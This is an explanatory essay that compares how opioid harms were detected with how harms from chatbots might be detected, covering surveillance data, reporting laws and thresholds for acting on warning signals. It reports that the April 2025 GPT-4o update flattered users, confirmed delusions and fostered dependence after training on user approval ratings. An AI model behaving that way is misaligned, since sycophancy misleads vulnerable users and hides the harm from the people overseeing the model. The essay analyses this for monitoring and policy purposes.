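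Vanderbilt's researchers could check in their existing records how many of the 17 patients who had used chatbots without apparent harm also came after GPT-4o's release. If 15 did, growing use and better recording would be a likely explanation for the rise in harmful cases. If only 10 did, harm would seem to have grown faster than recorded use, though with so few patients the difference could be due to chance.

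A stronger test would compare users of GPT-4o with users of other chatbots over the same months. Clinics would ask every new patient the same questions, and researchers would count cases per million users of each product, allowing each case the same time after onset to come to light. Counting per million users removes the effect of a growing user base, and equal follow-up removes the effect of recent cases having had less time to come to light. Suppose cases rose from 2 to 5 per million among ChatGPT users and from 2 to 4 per million among users of other chatbots. If awareness had grown equally for all chatbots, it would explain a doubling in both groups, and the remaining factor of 1.25 among ChatGPT users might be an effect of the model.

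However, news coverage may have focused on ChatGPT, which would make doctors and families quicker to suspect it than to suspect other chatbots. One could also check whether new cases became less common among ChatGPT users, but not among users of other chatbots, after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025. The Human Line data are poorly suited to this check because the form opened that month.

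## What do the opioid years teach, and where does the comparison fail?

Checking whether illness falls after a company withdraws a chatbot requires good records from before the withdrawal. American officials had few useful records when deaths from prescription painkillers began to rise in the 1990s.

The painkillers were opioids, a family of drugs that includes morphine, oxycodone and heroin. Opioids can cause addiction, and an overdose can stop a person's breathing. In 1996, Purdue Pharma began selling OxyContin, a tablet that releases oxycodone over 12 hours. Many people had already seen part of the problem by 2006, when *Increasing deaths from opioid analgesics in the United States* (Paulozzi, Budnitz and Xi, 2006) showed that deaths involving prescription opioids had nearly doubled, from 2,891 in 1999 to 5,528 in 2002.

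### A letter about hospital patients

In 1980, the New England Journal of Medicine published a five-sentence letter by Jane Porter and Hershel Jick of Boston University. According to Becker in The BMJ, the letter reported a low rate of addiction among 39,946 hospital patients, about a third of whom had received opioids. It could not show what happened to people who took opioids at home for months. David Juurlink of the University of Toronto told CBS News that hospital databases were so limited in 1980 that some cases may also have gone unrecorded.

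The Association of Health Care Journalists' *A cautionary tale* reports on a 2017 analysis, led by Juurlink, of 608 citations of the letter. Of these, 72% presented the letter as evidence that opioid treatment rarely led to addiction, and 81% didn't mention that the patients were in hospital. Citations more than doubled in 1996, the year OxyContin went on sale.

WNYC's *Doctor Who Wrote 1980 Letter On Painkillers Regrets That It Fed The Opioid Crisis* reports that the researchers believe these citations contributed to the crisis by easing doctors' worries. A count of citations can't establish that, because drug companies' marketing might have both persuaded doctors and made the letter popular. But doctors also received the same reassurance from other sources. *OxyContin Abuse and Diversion and Efforts to Address the Problem* (2003), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, describes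 a promotional video that Purdue sent to doctors from 1998, in which a physician stated that opioids cause addiction in fewer than 1% of patients. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found no adequate support for that figure. OxyContin's original label also described addiction as rare in patients who used opioids legitimately for pain. In 2001, the FDA added to the label that no data could establish the true rate.

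Papers could cite four-week chatbot trials in the same misleading way. One testable prediction is that most papers citing these trials as evidence of safety will omit their length. In a few years, anyone could check this by reading the citations, as Juurlink's team did for opioids.

### Who noticed, and when

The dates in this table come from GAO, Paulozzi and colleagues, and Washington State researchers.

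| When | Who | What they noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Treatment centers and emergency rooms in one area | New patients addicted to OxyContin |
| Early 2000 | Journalists in several states | Misuse and illegal sale of OxyContin, at first in rural areas |
| 2000 | King County, Washington | A 143% rise in opiate deaths between 1990 and 1999, counting heroin and painkillers together |
| February 2002 | Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) | 146 verified deaths involving OxyContin in 2000 and 2001 |
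| December 2003 | GAO | Data too poor to show whether misuse was worst where OxyContin was most available |
| 2005 | Franklin and colleagues | 32 deaths among injured workers in Washington State |
| July 2006 | Paulozzi and colleagues | The national rise in painkiller deaths |

Local observers noticed the harm years before it showed up in national figures, but only after OxyContin was already selling widely. Pharmacies had dispensed about 6.7 million prescriptions for it by the end of 1999. At one West Virginia clinic, up to half of the roughly 300 patients admitted in 2000 were there for OxyContin addiction. Staff at a clinic like that could see that something was wrong without statistical analysis, but they couldn't know whether other clinics were seeing the same thing.

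The DEA had verified OxyContin deaths in 2002, so the 2005 study was not the country's first report of deaths from prescription opioids, although a researcher describes it that way in the University of Washington's *Opioids and injured workers*. The study did have an advantage over most earlier reports. Because a workers' compensation system pays for injured workers' prescriptions, researchers could connect the drugs with what happened to the people who received them. Washington published dosing guidelines for doctors in 2007, and by 2010 the researchers were finding that the guidelines had begun to reduce deaths.

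The equivalent for chatbots might be a university that gives students a chatbot and also runs their health service. If the students consented, researchers could link their chatbot use to later illness. The opioid history suggests that a place like this will produce convincing evidence of a harm before national statistics do. Testing that prediction would require a dated list of early reports from both kinds of source, including reports that turn out to be wrong.

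National figures helped indicate where the methadone in poisonings was coming from, which local reports could not do. Doctors prescribe methadone for pain, while treatment programs use it for heroin addiction. Paulozzi and colleagues found that methadone poisonings rose by 213% between 1999 and 2002. Sales through pharmacies and other ordinary outlets rose by 175%, but distribution through treatment programs rose by only 43%, which suggested that pain prescriptions were the main source. The researchers couldn't rule out that some of the people who died would otherwise have died from heroin or cocaine.

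A similar comparison could help identify which chatbot features cause harm. If memory across conversations contributes to delusions, for example, cases should increase with the number of people who use memory, even if the total number of users stays the same.

Publishing the national figures didn't stop deaths from rising. According to the CDC, the death rate from prescription opioids rose from 1.4 per 100,000 people in 1999 to 5.4 in 2011, although it grew more slowly after 2006. A later CDC brief on deaths up to 2006 still mentioned "a lack of recognition of the extent of the problem".

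### Why the national figures were late

The newest deaths in the 2006 analysis were more than three years old. A suspected overdose usually requires toxicology tests before a coroner or medical examiner can complete the death certificate. The certificate then goes to a state office and on to a national center, where staff assign standard codes to the causes of death. The process is still slow. *Enhancing timeliness of drug overdose mortality surveillance* (Ward, Rock and colleagues, 2019) cites a finding that only 37.8% of overdose certificates reach the national database within 13 weeks, compared with 83.9% of all death certificates.

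Waiting longer would not have made the cause-of-death codes specific enough to identify OxyContin on their own. Deaths from accidental drug poisoning had been rising quickly since 1990, and by 1998 the death rate in the category for opiates had at least doubled. But until 1999, that category combined heroin with prescription painkillers, so an analyst could reasonably have assumed that heroin was causing the increase. The newer codes separate the two, but they still group oxycodone, the opioid in OxyContin, with codeine, hydrocodone and morphine.

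Many death certificates don't name a drug. In Paulozzi and colleagues' data for 2002, 3,635 of 15,125 deaths (24%) listed only unspecified drugs. Slavova, Delcher and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological Complexities in Quantifying Rates of Fatal Opioid-Related Overdose*, put the more recent national figure at about 20%. The share depends on who fills in the certificate. States with a centralized medical examiner system named a drug on 92% of certificates on average, compared with 62% in states that relied on coroners. Slavova and colleagues cite an estimate that some 70,000 accidental opioid deaths between 1999 and 2015 weren't counted as opioid deaths because the drug names were missing.

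Better recording of a harm can look like an increase in the harm. In South Carolina, the recorded death rate from prescription opioids rose from 4.7 per 100,000 in 2013 to 9.3 in 2014. Over the same period, the share of overdose death certificates that named a drug rose from 57.7% to 94.4%, because the state had started collecting drug names for every death. If prescription opioids were as common in the deaths with no named drug as in the others, the true rate rose from about 8.1 to 9.9, an increase of 21% rather than the 98% in the published figures.

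Hospitals that add a chatbot question to their forms should expect a similar jump. A region could measure it by introducing the question in half of its hospitals six months before the rest. If recorded cases doubled only in the hospitals that had started asking, the new question would probably be the reason.

Emergency departments offered faster data than death certificates, but the Drug Abuse Warning Network collected their records in only 21 metropolitan areas. GAO points out that the network could not produce estimates for rural areas, where OxyContin misuse was reportedly most common at first. Its data were also about a year old and seldom identified a brand. GAO concluded that the available data on misuse were "not reliable, comprehensive, or timely", and the DEA agreed.

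Chatbot monitoring could have a blind spot similar to the rural one in the opioid years. A system that follows only the most popular chatbots might miss a harm that begins on a small companion app. One could test for this by comparing the date of the first complaints about a small app with the date the monitoring system first detected a problem.

### What the manufacturer could see

Purdue had better data than the government on where its drug was going. Its sales representatives received daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports of how many opioid prescriptions individual doctors had written, and used them to decide whom to visit. Purdue did not tell representatives to look for signs of misuse until the fall of 2002. The 11 signs included a sudden unexplained change in a doctor's prescribing and large numbers of patients who paid in cash. By September 2003, Purdue had referred 39 doctors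 and other health professionals to the authorities, mostly because of reports from its sales force.

In 2001, Purdue tried to predict which counties would become "hot spots" for OxyContin misuse. It abandoned the program the next year, after concluding that nearly two-thirds of the counties it had identified had no problem. A positive predictive value of just over a third may still have been good enough to be useful. If 5% of all counties had a serious problem, a list on which 35% did would be seven times better than choosing counties at random, and calling the hospital in each listed county would have cost very little. It's also unclear how Purdue could be confident that a county had no misuse when reliable data on misuse did not exist.

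Court cases have revealed more about what Purdue knew. OxyContin releases its dose slowly only if the patient swallows the tablet whole. *Pain Therapy Guided by Purpose and Perspective in Light of the Opioid Epidemic* reports that, when OxyContin went on sale, it was already known that 68% of the drug could be extracted from a crushed tablet. The label warned against crushing the tablets, but it also stated that slow release was believed to reduce the potential for abuse. FDA officials told GAO that neither they nor other experts had expected crushing and injecting the drug to become widespread.

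In 2007, three Purdue executives pleaded guilty to misbranding OxyContin, and an affiliated company paid $470 million in fines to federal and state agencies. Those cases concerned how Purdue had described the drug and don't establish when the company first knew that deaths were rising. *Understanding the demographics of the opioid overdose death crisis* describes internal documents from lawsuits and investigations in three states, including survey research on states where doctors had to write certain prescriptions on triplicate forms. The research suggested that doctors there were less willing to prescribe strong opioids because they worried about government oversight. Purdue therefore had evidence about how monitoring might affect its sales.

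The history suggests that a chatbot company's growth team may have evidence of harm before its safety team looks for it. Independent researchers could test this with OpenAI's usage data from the spring of 2025, when an update made GPT-4o too sycophantic. They would receive only the figures the company used at the time to track engagement, and would decide week by week whether to raise an alarm. They should also receive data from several uneventful months, without being told which months those were, because people who know that something went wrong can find warning signs almost anywhere.

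Purdue also started one of the main systems for monitoring opioid misuse. In 2001, the FDA and Purdue began working on a plan to manage OxyContin's risks, and as part of it Purdue developed RADARS (Researched Abuse, Diversion and Addiction-Related Surveillance). RADARS covered several companies' opioids and estimated local rates of misuse. Outsiders had an obvious reason to distrust it, because Purdue had the most to lose from its findings. A Denver nonprofit later took charge of RADARS, and researchers used its data to study deaths. A chatbot company's monitoring could likewise pass to a nonprofit. The new operator could then easily check whether the company's figures had been trustworthy by counting the same months again.

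### Faster indicators

Poison centers, which advise callers about possible poisonings, can report a call within an hour. Dasgupta, Davis and colleagues (2012), in *Using Poison Center Exposure Calls to Predict Methadone Poisoning Deaths*, tested whether these calls could stand in for death records, which were then four years late. They chose methadone because it was the only prescription opioid with its own code in the death data. RADARS supplied about 4,200 calls from 29 states in 2006 and 2007, and death certificates from the same states listed 5,137 methadone deaths.

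The number of calls explained 77% of the variation in deaths between states (on a logarithmic scale) in a model that did not adjust for population. This makes the 77% weaker evidence of a link, because a state with more people will have more calls and more deaths even if the two are otherwise unrelated. The link remained after the researchers adjusted for population.

The study also supports using calls to find where deaths are common more strongly than using them to detect when deaths are rising. Between 2006 and 2007, calls rose from 1.4 to 1.6 per 100,000 people, while deaths stayed at 1.8. An official who relied on the calls might have warned of an increase in deaths that wasn't happening. Early warning depends on detecting changes over time, and two years of data are too few to settle whether calls can do that.

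New York City's medical examiner uses evidence from the death scene instead of waiting for toxicology results. *Predicting accidental drug overdose as the cause of fatality in near real-time* (Hochstatter, Rastogi and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that sorts deaths within 72 hours by how likely they are to be accidental overdoses. Drug use just before death puts a case in the most likely group, while only a history of drug use puts it in the least likely. In 2018, the tool had a sensitivity of 77% and a positive predictive value of 79%.

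The tool's sensitivity fell to 66% in 2020, probably because the office changed which bodies it brought in for examination during the pandemic. Confirmed overdoses rose by 49% that year, from 1,491 to 2,218, but the number of deaths the tool flagged rose by only 26%. The tool still detected an increase, but missed about half of it.

Software can also save time later in the process. Ward and colleagues trained a classifier to read the text of Kentucky death certificates before anyone had coded them. It found 891 of 912 overdose deaths and wrongly flagged 35 others. Such a classifier removes the wait for coding but not the longer wait for toxicology.

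The most ambitious attempt, *Estimating Weekly National Opioid Overdose Deaths in Near Real Time* (Sumner, Bowen and colleagues, 2022), combined data from five sources: emergency visits for overdoses, laboratory tests of drugs seized by police, Google searches, Twitter and Reddit. The researchers trained a statistical model on past deaths, then used it to estimate each week's deaths in 2018 and 2019 from that week's data alone. They left a gap of at least a year between the training data and the weeks they estimated, to imitate the delay in real death records.

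| Method | Error for 2018 | Error for 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Projecting past deaths forward | +32.8% | −4.1% |
| Online sources only | −6.7% | +8.2% |
| Emergency visits and seized drugs | +2.9% | +1.3% |
| All five sources | +1.0% | −1.1% |

Opioid deaths fell in 2018 after rising for many years. A projection from past deaths missed the change badly, while a model that combined data sources got the annual total almost exactly right. Emergency visits were the most useful source, probably because they are the closest to death.

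The weekly estimates were much weaker: they were off by about 5.5% on average, and their correlation with actual weekly deaths was only 0.30 in 2018 and 0.42 in 2019. Overestimates in some weeks had canceled out underestimates in others. In 2018, the typical weekly error was about 60 deaths out of roughly 900, so a sudden jump of 10% would have been hard to distinguish from an ordinary error. Errors of that size may be acceptable when tracking an epidemic that develops over years, but a chatbot can change overnight.

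A similar model for chatbots might combine flagged conversations, calls to crisis lines, messages to support groups and emergency visits. It should at least predict next month's cases better than a projection from past cases. But Sumner and colleagues could calculate their model's errors only because an official count of deaths eventually became available. Nobody has an equivalent count for delusions reinforced by chatbots or dependence on companion chatbots. A television documentary could make all four indicators rise, and researchers would have no count to check them against. They would first need reliable counts from a few places, such as sentinel clinics that ask every patient about chatbots.

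### After the 2010 reformulation

In 2010, Purdue replaced OxyContin with a version designed to be harder to misuse. *Purdue's development of abuse-deterrent formulation opioids as a response to market competition* (DiMario, Knight and colleagues, 2026) examines more than 80 internal documents and concludes that Purdue first proposed such a version to protect its patents and block a cheaper generic. After Purdue won a lawsuit against a competitor in 2006, it slowed development until 2009. Purdue's motives don't show whether the new tablets reduced harm, because a company can make a product safer for commercial reasons.

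Data on sales and misuse of the new tablets can't show that either. Heroin deaths in the United States rose steeply after 2010, and some of those who died had probably switched from prescription opioids. It is harder to establish how much of the rise the new tablets caused, because the supply and price of heroin also affect how many people use it.

In an earlier example from 1982, the maker of Talwin, another opioid painkiller, added a drug that blocked the high when people injected it. Misuse of Talwin fell sharply, and officials considered the change a success. DiMario and colleagues note that cheaper heroin was becoming available at about the same time, so it remains unclear which caused the fall.

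Whether changing a drug appears to save lives can depend on which deaths officials count. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 people misuse a pill that kills 1% of them a year. After the manufacturer changes the pill, 400 continue to misuse it, 300 stop and 300 switch to a drug that kills 3% a year. Annual deaths from the pill would fall from 10 to 4, but deaths from both drugs combined would rise from 10 to 13.

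| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People misusing the pill | 1,000 | 400 |
| People misusing either drug | 1,000 | 700 |
| Deaths from the pill | 10 | 4 |
| Deaths from either drug | 10 | 13 |

The manufacturer could truthfully report that misuse of its product had fallen by 60%, even though more people were dying. If only 100 people had switched drugs and 500 had stopped, there would have been 7 deaths, and the change would have saved lives. The manufacturer's figures would be the same in both cases.

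The corresponding claim about chatbots is that when a company makes its chatbot less willing to confirm delusions or act as a romantic partner, harm on that chatbot will fall more than harm among the people who were using it. To test this, researchers would recruit users before the change and question them every month for a year, including those who stop using the chatbot. They would ask about sleep, friendships, unusual beliefs and use of other chatbots.

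The claim that people who lose a chatbot will look for a substitute could easily be false. People who are physically dependent on opioids become ill without them, so they have a strong reason to find a substitute. Nobody has shown that losing a chatbot has a comparable effect, and some users may stop using chatbots.

### Where the comparison fails

Opioids and chatbots differ in ways that affect how quickly anyone could detect harm.

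| | Prescription opioids | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Record of exposure | Prescriptions, but not who took the pills | Every message, with the time and model version |
| Changes to the product | OxyContin kept its original formulation for 14 years | A new version every few weeks or months |
| Test for involvement | Toxicology | None, although there may be a transcript |
| Gatekeeper | A doctor and a pharmacist | Usually none |
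| Main outcome | Overdose death, which has a code | No agreed diagnosis |
| Size of the harm | At least 5,528 deaths in 2002 | Unknown |

Compared with opioids, the greatest advantage in detecting harms from chatbots is the record of exposure. In states that investigated their opioid deaths, most people who died by accident had no prescription for the drug, so even perfect prescription records would usually have identified someone other than the person who died. The person typing to a chatbot is usually the person at risk, and the company's telemetry shows what they typed.

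Rapid changes to the product make old data much less useful. OxyContin was still on sale in its original form when the national figures appeared in 2006, so they could still inform decisions about it. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, restored it for paying users within days, and retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026, about 21 months after its release. A national count as slow as the one for painkillers would not cover the model's last months until the second half of 2029. But a company that finds a fault can correct it for every user within days, whereas Washington State had to persuade thousands of doctors to prescribe differently.

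The lack of a test for chatbot harm is harder to overcome. A laboratory can find oxycodone in a dead person's blood, and a medical examiner then judges whether there was enough to have contributed to the death. A transcript contains more detail than a blood test, but nobody knows how much agreement from a chatbot is dangerous, or for whom. The opioid figures were incomplete even with laboratory tests and official codes, so chatbot figures are likely to be worse.

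Legitimate need is hard to measure for both opioids and chatbots. The DEA limits how much oxycodone companies can buy, but it told GAO that it struggled to choose a limit because nobody could directly measure how much patients legitimately needed. Many people were in severe pain, and OxyContin helped some of them. Chatbots also help people, and a regulator who tried to limit chatbot companionship would have no better measure of how much users need.

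A critic could object that the comparison invites readers to assume chatbots will prove as harmful as opioids, which the evidence does not show. More than 800,000 Americans died of opioid overdoses between 1999 and 2023, according to DiMario and colleagues, while the searches of psychiatric records in Denmark and Tennessee found a total of 66 patients whom a chatbot might have harmed.

The comparison is about how harms are detected, not how severe they are. Records that omit product names or arrive late, and clinics that aren't representative, would delay the discovery of a small harm as well as a large one. In 1999, officials could not have told from their data whether they were facing a small harm or a large one.

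This answers only part of the objection. How much a society should spend on monitoring depends on how bad the harm might be, and we can't infer that for chatbots from the opioid history. The opioid case was also chosen because its early warnings turned out to be right. Treatment centers and journalists have surely raised alarms about other products that later proved harmless, but few people write histories of those. The OxyContin case therefore can't show how often early local alarms are correct, which a regulator would want to know before acting on one.

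## What must companies report, and when should a signal lead to action?

In April 2025, as OpenAI prepared to give every ChatGPT user an updated version of GPT-4o, some of its expert testers thought the new version felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because nearly everything else it had measured looked good.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI's engineers built many candidate versions of ChatGPT and kept the few that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests, in which some users get a new version while others keep the old one. Users preferred the answers of one candidate, called HH inside the company, and were more likely to return to it daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's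 tone thought HH prolonged conversations and flattered users too much.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a similar account. Tests of the model's behavior generally looked good, but OpenAI's pre-launch tests did not include one for sycophancy. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the A/B results and decided to launch the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

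The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. Users complained immediately. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. On Sunday night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The testers had only an impression to weigh against figures from real users, and those figures had the same flaw as the model. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training signals, and it believes this helped weaken the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The A/B test then judged the model partly by the same kind of ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well on it. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus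 on short-term feedback.

The figures also mattered to the business. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the share of people who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of ChatGPT's success by April 2025. The bookkeeper, who comes back every night after trying to stop, counts as a success by that measure.

Withdrawing HH solved only part of the problem. OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates, which included the restored version, were too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because it was better at math, science and coding than earlier versions. GPT-4o remained the default model until August.

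There had been an earlier warning in March, when Altman and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. At the time, OpenAI's investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but did not yet search conversations for signs of psychological distress. So the company took months to deal with a fault that mostly appeared in long private conversations, though it reacted within days to one that thousands of people could see and mock.

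After the rollback, OpenAI promised to block future launches if testers had bad impressions of a model, even when A/B tests look good. Keeping that promise may make it harder to gain users. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the newer, safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

### What the law requires companies to report

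None of the laws in California, New York or the European Union requires companies to report how many users show signs of dependence or delusions. The table includes one California law that takes effect in 2027, and the draft version of China's rules.

| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | What they report, and when | Would it reveal a rise in dependence or delusions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots, to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention | Number of crisis referrals and a description of protocols, yearly from July 2027 | No |
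| California's Adam's Law | Operators that admit children, to the Attorney General | Summaries of audits, the first of which are due by January 2029 | Only among children, and only if the auditor looks for one |
| New York's companion law | Nobody | Nothing | No |
| China's draft rules of December 2025 | Providers of human-like AI services, to provincial regulators | Safety assessments at launch, after major changes and when a service becomes large | Possibly, for dependence |
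| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, to the EU's AI Office | Individual serious incidents, within days | It might reveal severe cases, but no rate |
| EU Digital Services Act | Very large platforms and search engines, to approved researchers | Data that the researchers request | Yes, if the law covers the chatbot and somebody does the study |
| US Federal Trade Commission's 2025 orders | Seven companies, to the commission | One set of answers about companion chatbots and young people | Not to the public so far |

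California's SB 243 took effect in January 2026. According to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), the law defines a companion chatbot by what the system can do, so it probably also covers some general-purpose chatbots. The law requires operators to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service and, from July 2027, to report how many referrals they made in the previous calendar year (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025).

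A count of referrals measures a company's response more than its users' health. A company whose detector doesn't work at all will report none. Suppose 10,000 users each write about suicide once a year, and a company's detector catches 6,000 of them the first year and 9,000 the next, after engineers improve it. The company will report 50% more referrals, although its users are no worse off and more of them were offered help.

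The law allows the report to include only the listed items, so it won't give the number of users either. The law also requires operators to use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts, but not to report the measurements. According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier draft would have required operators to report how often users or chatbots raised suicidal thoughts, and to undergo regular outside audits. Even that would have missed the bookkeeper and the delivery driver, since neither mentioned suicide. The reports will also be slow, since a rise that began in January 2026 would not become public for at least eighteen months.

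Adam's Law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, goes much further for children. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that the law is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after ChatGPT gave him advice on how to do it. OpenAI supported the law. Most of the law's duties begin in July 2027. The text published by CalMatters (2026) requires operators to assess the risks to children before they release a new or substantially modified chatbot. Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from flattering children excessively, claiming to be conscious or encouraging children to rely on them for emotional support.

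Several of those measures directly concern dependence and delusions, but most of the information the law produces about harm will stay with the companies. Anyone will be able to report an incident involving a child, but the report will go to the operator. Operators must assess harms that include severe psychological harm "to a reasonable child". A company might argue that this excludes harm that affects only unusually vulnerable children, the kind of rare harm that is hardest to notice.

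New York's AI companion law has been in force since 5 November 2025, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025). It requires a reminder at least every three hours that the user is not talking to a human. It also requires reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services, according to the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025). None of the five sections in the New York State Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Companion Models* (2025) covers reporting, so the state will not learn how often companies give these reminders, detect suicidal thoughts or refer users to crisis services.

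China's internet regulator came closer to asking about dependence itself in its draft rules of December 2025, which would require providers to assess users' emotions and dependence and to intervene when they found addiction. Providers' safety assessments would cover how long people use a service and how the provider identifies users at high risk. A regulator could compare such assessments from many companies if the companies defined dependence in the same way.

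Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents, which include deaths and serious harm to health. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of 10 days for a death and 15 days for serious harm to physical or mental health. This is much faster than annual reporting, but the developer must know about the incident and have reason to suspect that its model contributed. If a hospital admitted the driver, OpenAI might never hear of it. The bookkeeper's lateness and unreturned calls would probably not count as serious harm to health. The Act has a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, but its list of high-risk uses does not mention companion chatbots. The EU has also postponed the rules for high-risk systems until at least December 2027.

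Researchers could learn more through the Digital Services Act, which lets approved researchers request internal data from platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The research must concern systemic risks, which include serious harm to mental well-being. A chatbot isn't clearly a platform or a search engine. If the Commission designated one because of its search function, the company could argue that companion conversations aren't searches.

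In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they measure and monitor harm to children and teenagers from companion chatbots. The FTC does not appear to have published findings from their answers. Its similar study of social media companies took almost four years, from December 2020 to September 2024, longer than GPT-4o was available in ChatGPT.

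The FTC has since become more active. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reported a new investigation in September 2026. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that the agency had demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic over consumer harms. There is no public sign that these demands resulted from the companion orders.

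To reveal a rise in dependence or delusions, a company could report each quarter, instead of a count of referrals, its number of active users by age group and the number who met a published definition of each harm. It would also give its classifier's error rates and mark any change to the classifier or the definitions. Reporting how often the chatbot reinforced delusions in a fixed set of test conversations would help readers tell a change in the model from a change in its users.

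### Four steps from a signal to a withdrawal

A report is useful only if somebody acts on it, but proof of harm can take years. A company or regulator can act before then by accepting weaker evidence for less burdensome responses.

| Step | Evidence that would justify it | Reason to stop or reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Review transcripts | A few similar reports, or an objection from an expert tester | Reviewers find no common fault |
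| Begin a targeted study | The same fault in several unconnected cases, or a rise in confirmed cases | The study finds no increase, and was large enough to detect one that mattered |
| Make a reversible change | A plausible cause, and a change that few users would miss | Harm doesn't fall, or other users get worse |
| Restrict or withdraw the product | Good evidence of serious harm that smaller changes haven't reduced | A corrected version passes the tests that the old one failed |

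Suppose three families report within ten days that a chatbot encouraged a relative to decode messages in public signals. Reviewers read the transcripts, with permission, and find that all three conversations took place after the same update. They send the opening messages 100 times each to the version before the update and to the current one. If the old version encourages the decoding in 5 of the conversations and the new one in 40, the company has found a fault within a few days. It doesn't yet know whether the fault made anybody ill, but it has good reason to restore the old version while it finds out.

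The company does not have to take the steps in order. In 1999, the CDC asked doctors to postpone RotaShield after only 15 reports, because a pause before rotavirus season would do little harm. OpenAI could withdraw HH quickly because it still had the previous version and could restore it in a day. A company that deletes old versions, or makes other products depend on the new one, loses this option.

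A change that engineers can undo may still be irreversible for a user. Turning off memory for a week is a minor inconvenience to someone who uses a chatbot for recipes, but someone who has talked to the same companion for two years may find that it no longer recognizes them, and restoring the memory later doesn't undo that experience. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, some users felt that they had lost a friend. For companion apps, the reversible step should usually be narrow, such as stopping the companion from confirming a user's belief that they are being followed, without changing its name, voice or memories.

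### The cost of waiting and the cost of a false alarm

If a chatbot fault seriously harmed one in every 100,000 users a month, most doctors would never see a case. But among a billion users, it would harm 10,000 people a month, or about 330 a day. Waiting for a three-month study before acting would allow another 30,000 people to be harmed, and waiting eighteen months for an annual report would allow 180,000.

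Acting on a false alarm can also harm people. Suppose the company responds by making the chatbot more reserved about emotional matters, and 50 million users had been getting comfort from those conversations. If one in 50,000 of them becomes seriously worse each month without that comfort, the change harms 1,000 people a month, whether or not the alarm was right. The retired translator might be one of them.

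If the alarm is right, suppose the change prevents half of the 10,000 cases, or 5,000 a month. On average, the change then does more good than harm when

chance that the alarm is right × 5,000 > 1,000

so the company should make the change if the chance is above 20%. A less disruptive change that harmed only 100 people a month would be worth making at a chance of 2%. One that harmed 6,000 a month would not be worth making even if the alarm were certainly right, and the company would need to find a better one.

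The company can also study the problem before or while it acts. This table compares three policies over a year, assuming that a two-month study always gives the right answer. Each figure is the average number of people the change spares from serious harm, minus the number it harms.

| Chance that the alarm is right | Make the change and keep it | Study first, then change only if the alarm was right | Change now, study, and reverse if the alarm was false |
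|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −6,000 | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| 30% | 6,000 | 12,000 | 13,000 |
| 50% | 18,000 | 20,000 | 23,000 |

It is better to study first at 10%, but to make the change at once and study at the same time at 30% or 50%. Keeping the change without checking is the worst of the three options in every row, because the company may go on withholding help for no reason.

Real studies are sometimes wrong, and these figures treat all serious harm as equal. They also ignore the milder loss to the rest of the 50 million people, which a regulator might reasonably count. Nobody knows the true numbers for any current chatbot. The calculation is still useful because people who disagree about the result have to say which number they dispute. One person may think the alarm is probably false, while another thinks losing a companion does more damage than the company assumes. Different research would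 settle each question.

A company can sometimes make a change and study its effects at the same time by giving the new version to a random half of its users. This protects only half of them at first, but it can show whether the change works and whether people who valued the old version are doing worse.

### Thresholds fixed in advance

In April 2025, OpenAI decided how much weight to give its testers after it had seen that users liked the update. By then, anyone who wanted to launch could cite a figure in support. A company that sets its thresholds before the results arrive doesn't yet know which products those thresholds will delay, so it can more easily be honest about how much evidence should be enough.

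OpenAI promised to take testers' impressions seriously without specifying how strong an impression must be to prompt action. A more precise rule might be that if two of six testers, working separately, report excessive flattery, the launch waits until the model passes a sycophancy test. After a launch, the company could use a sequential test, as vaccine researchers do, with the alarm level fixed before monitoring begins. Each threshold should have a deadline and a named decision-maker. If that person hasn't decided by the deadline, the next step should go ahead automatically.

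If a company must act once it reaches a threshold of 100 confirmed cases, it has a reason to confirm cases slowly. It would help to limit how long a report can wait for review and to count overdue reports as confirmed. The people writing the rules also can't anticipate every kind of harm. In 2023, they would probably not have thought to count people who believed they had discovered a mathematical formula that could break the internet. Reviewers should therefore be free to raise an alarm over a single transcript, even when every count is below its threshold.

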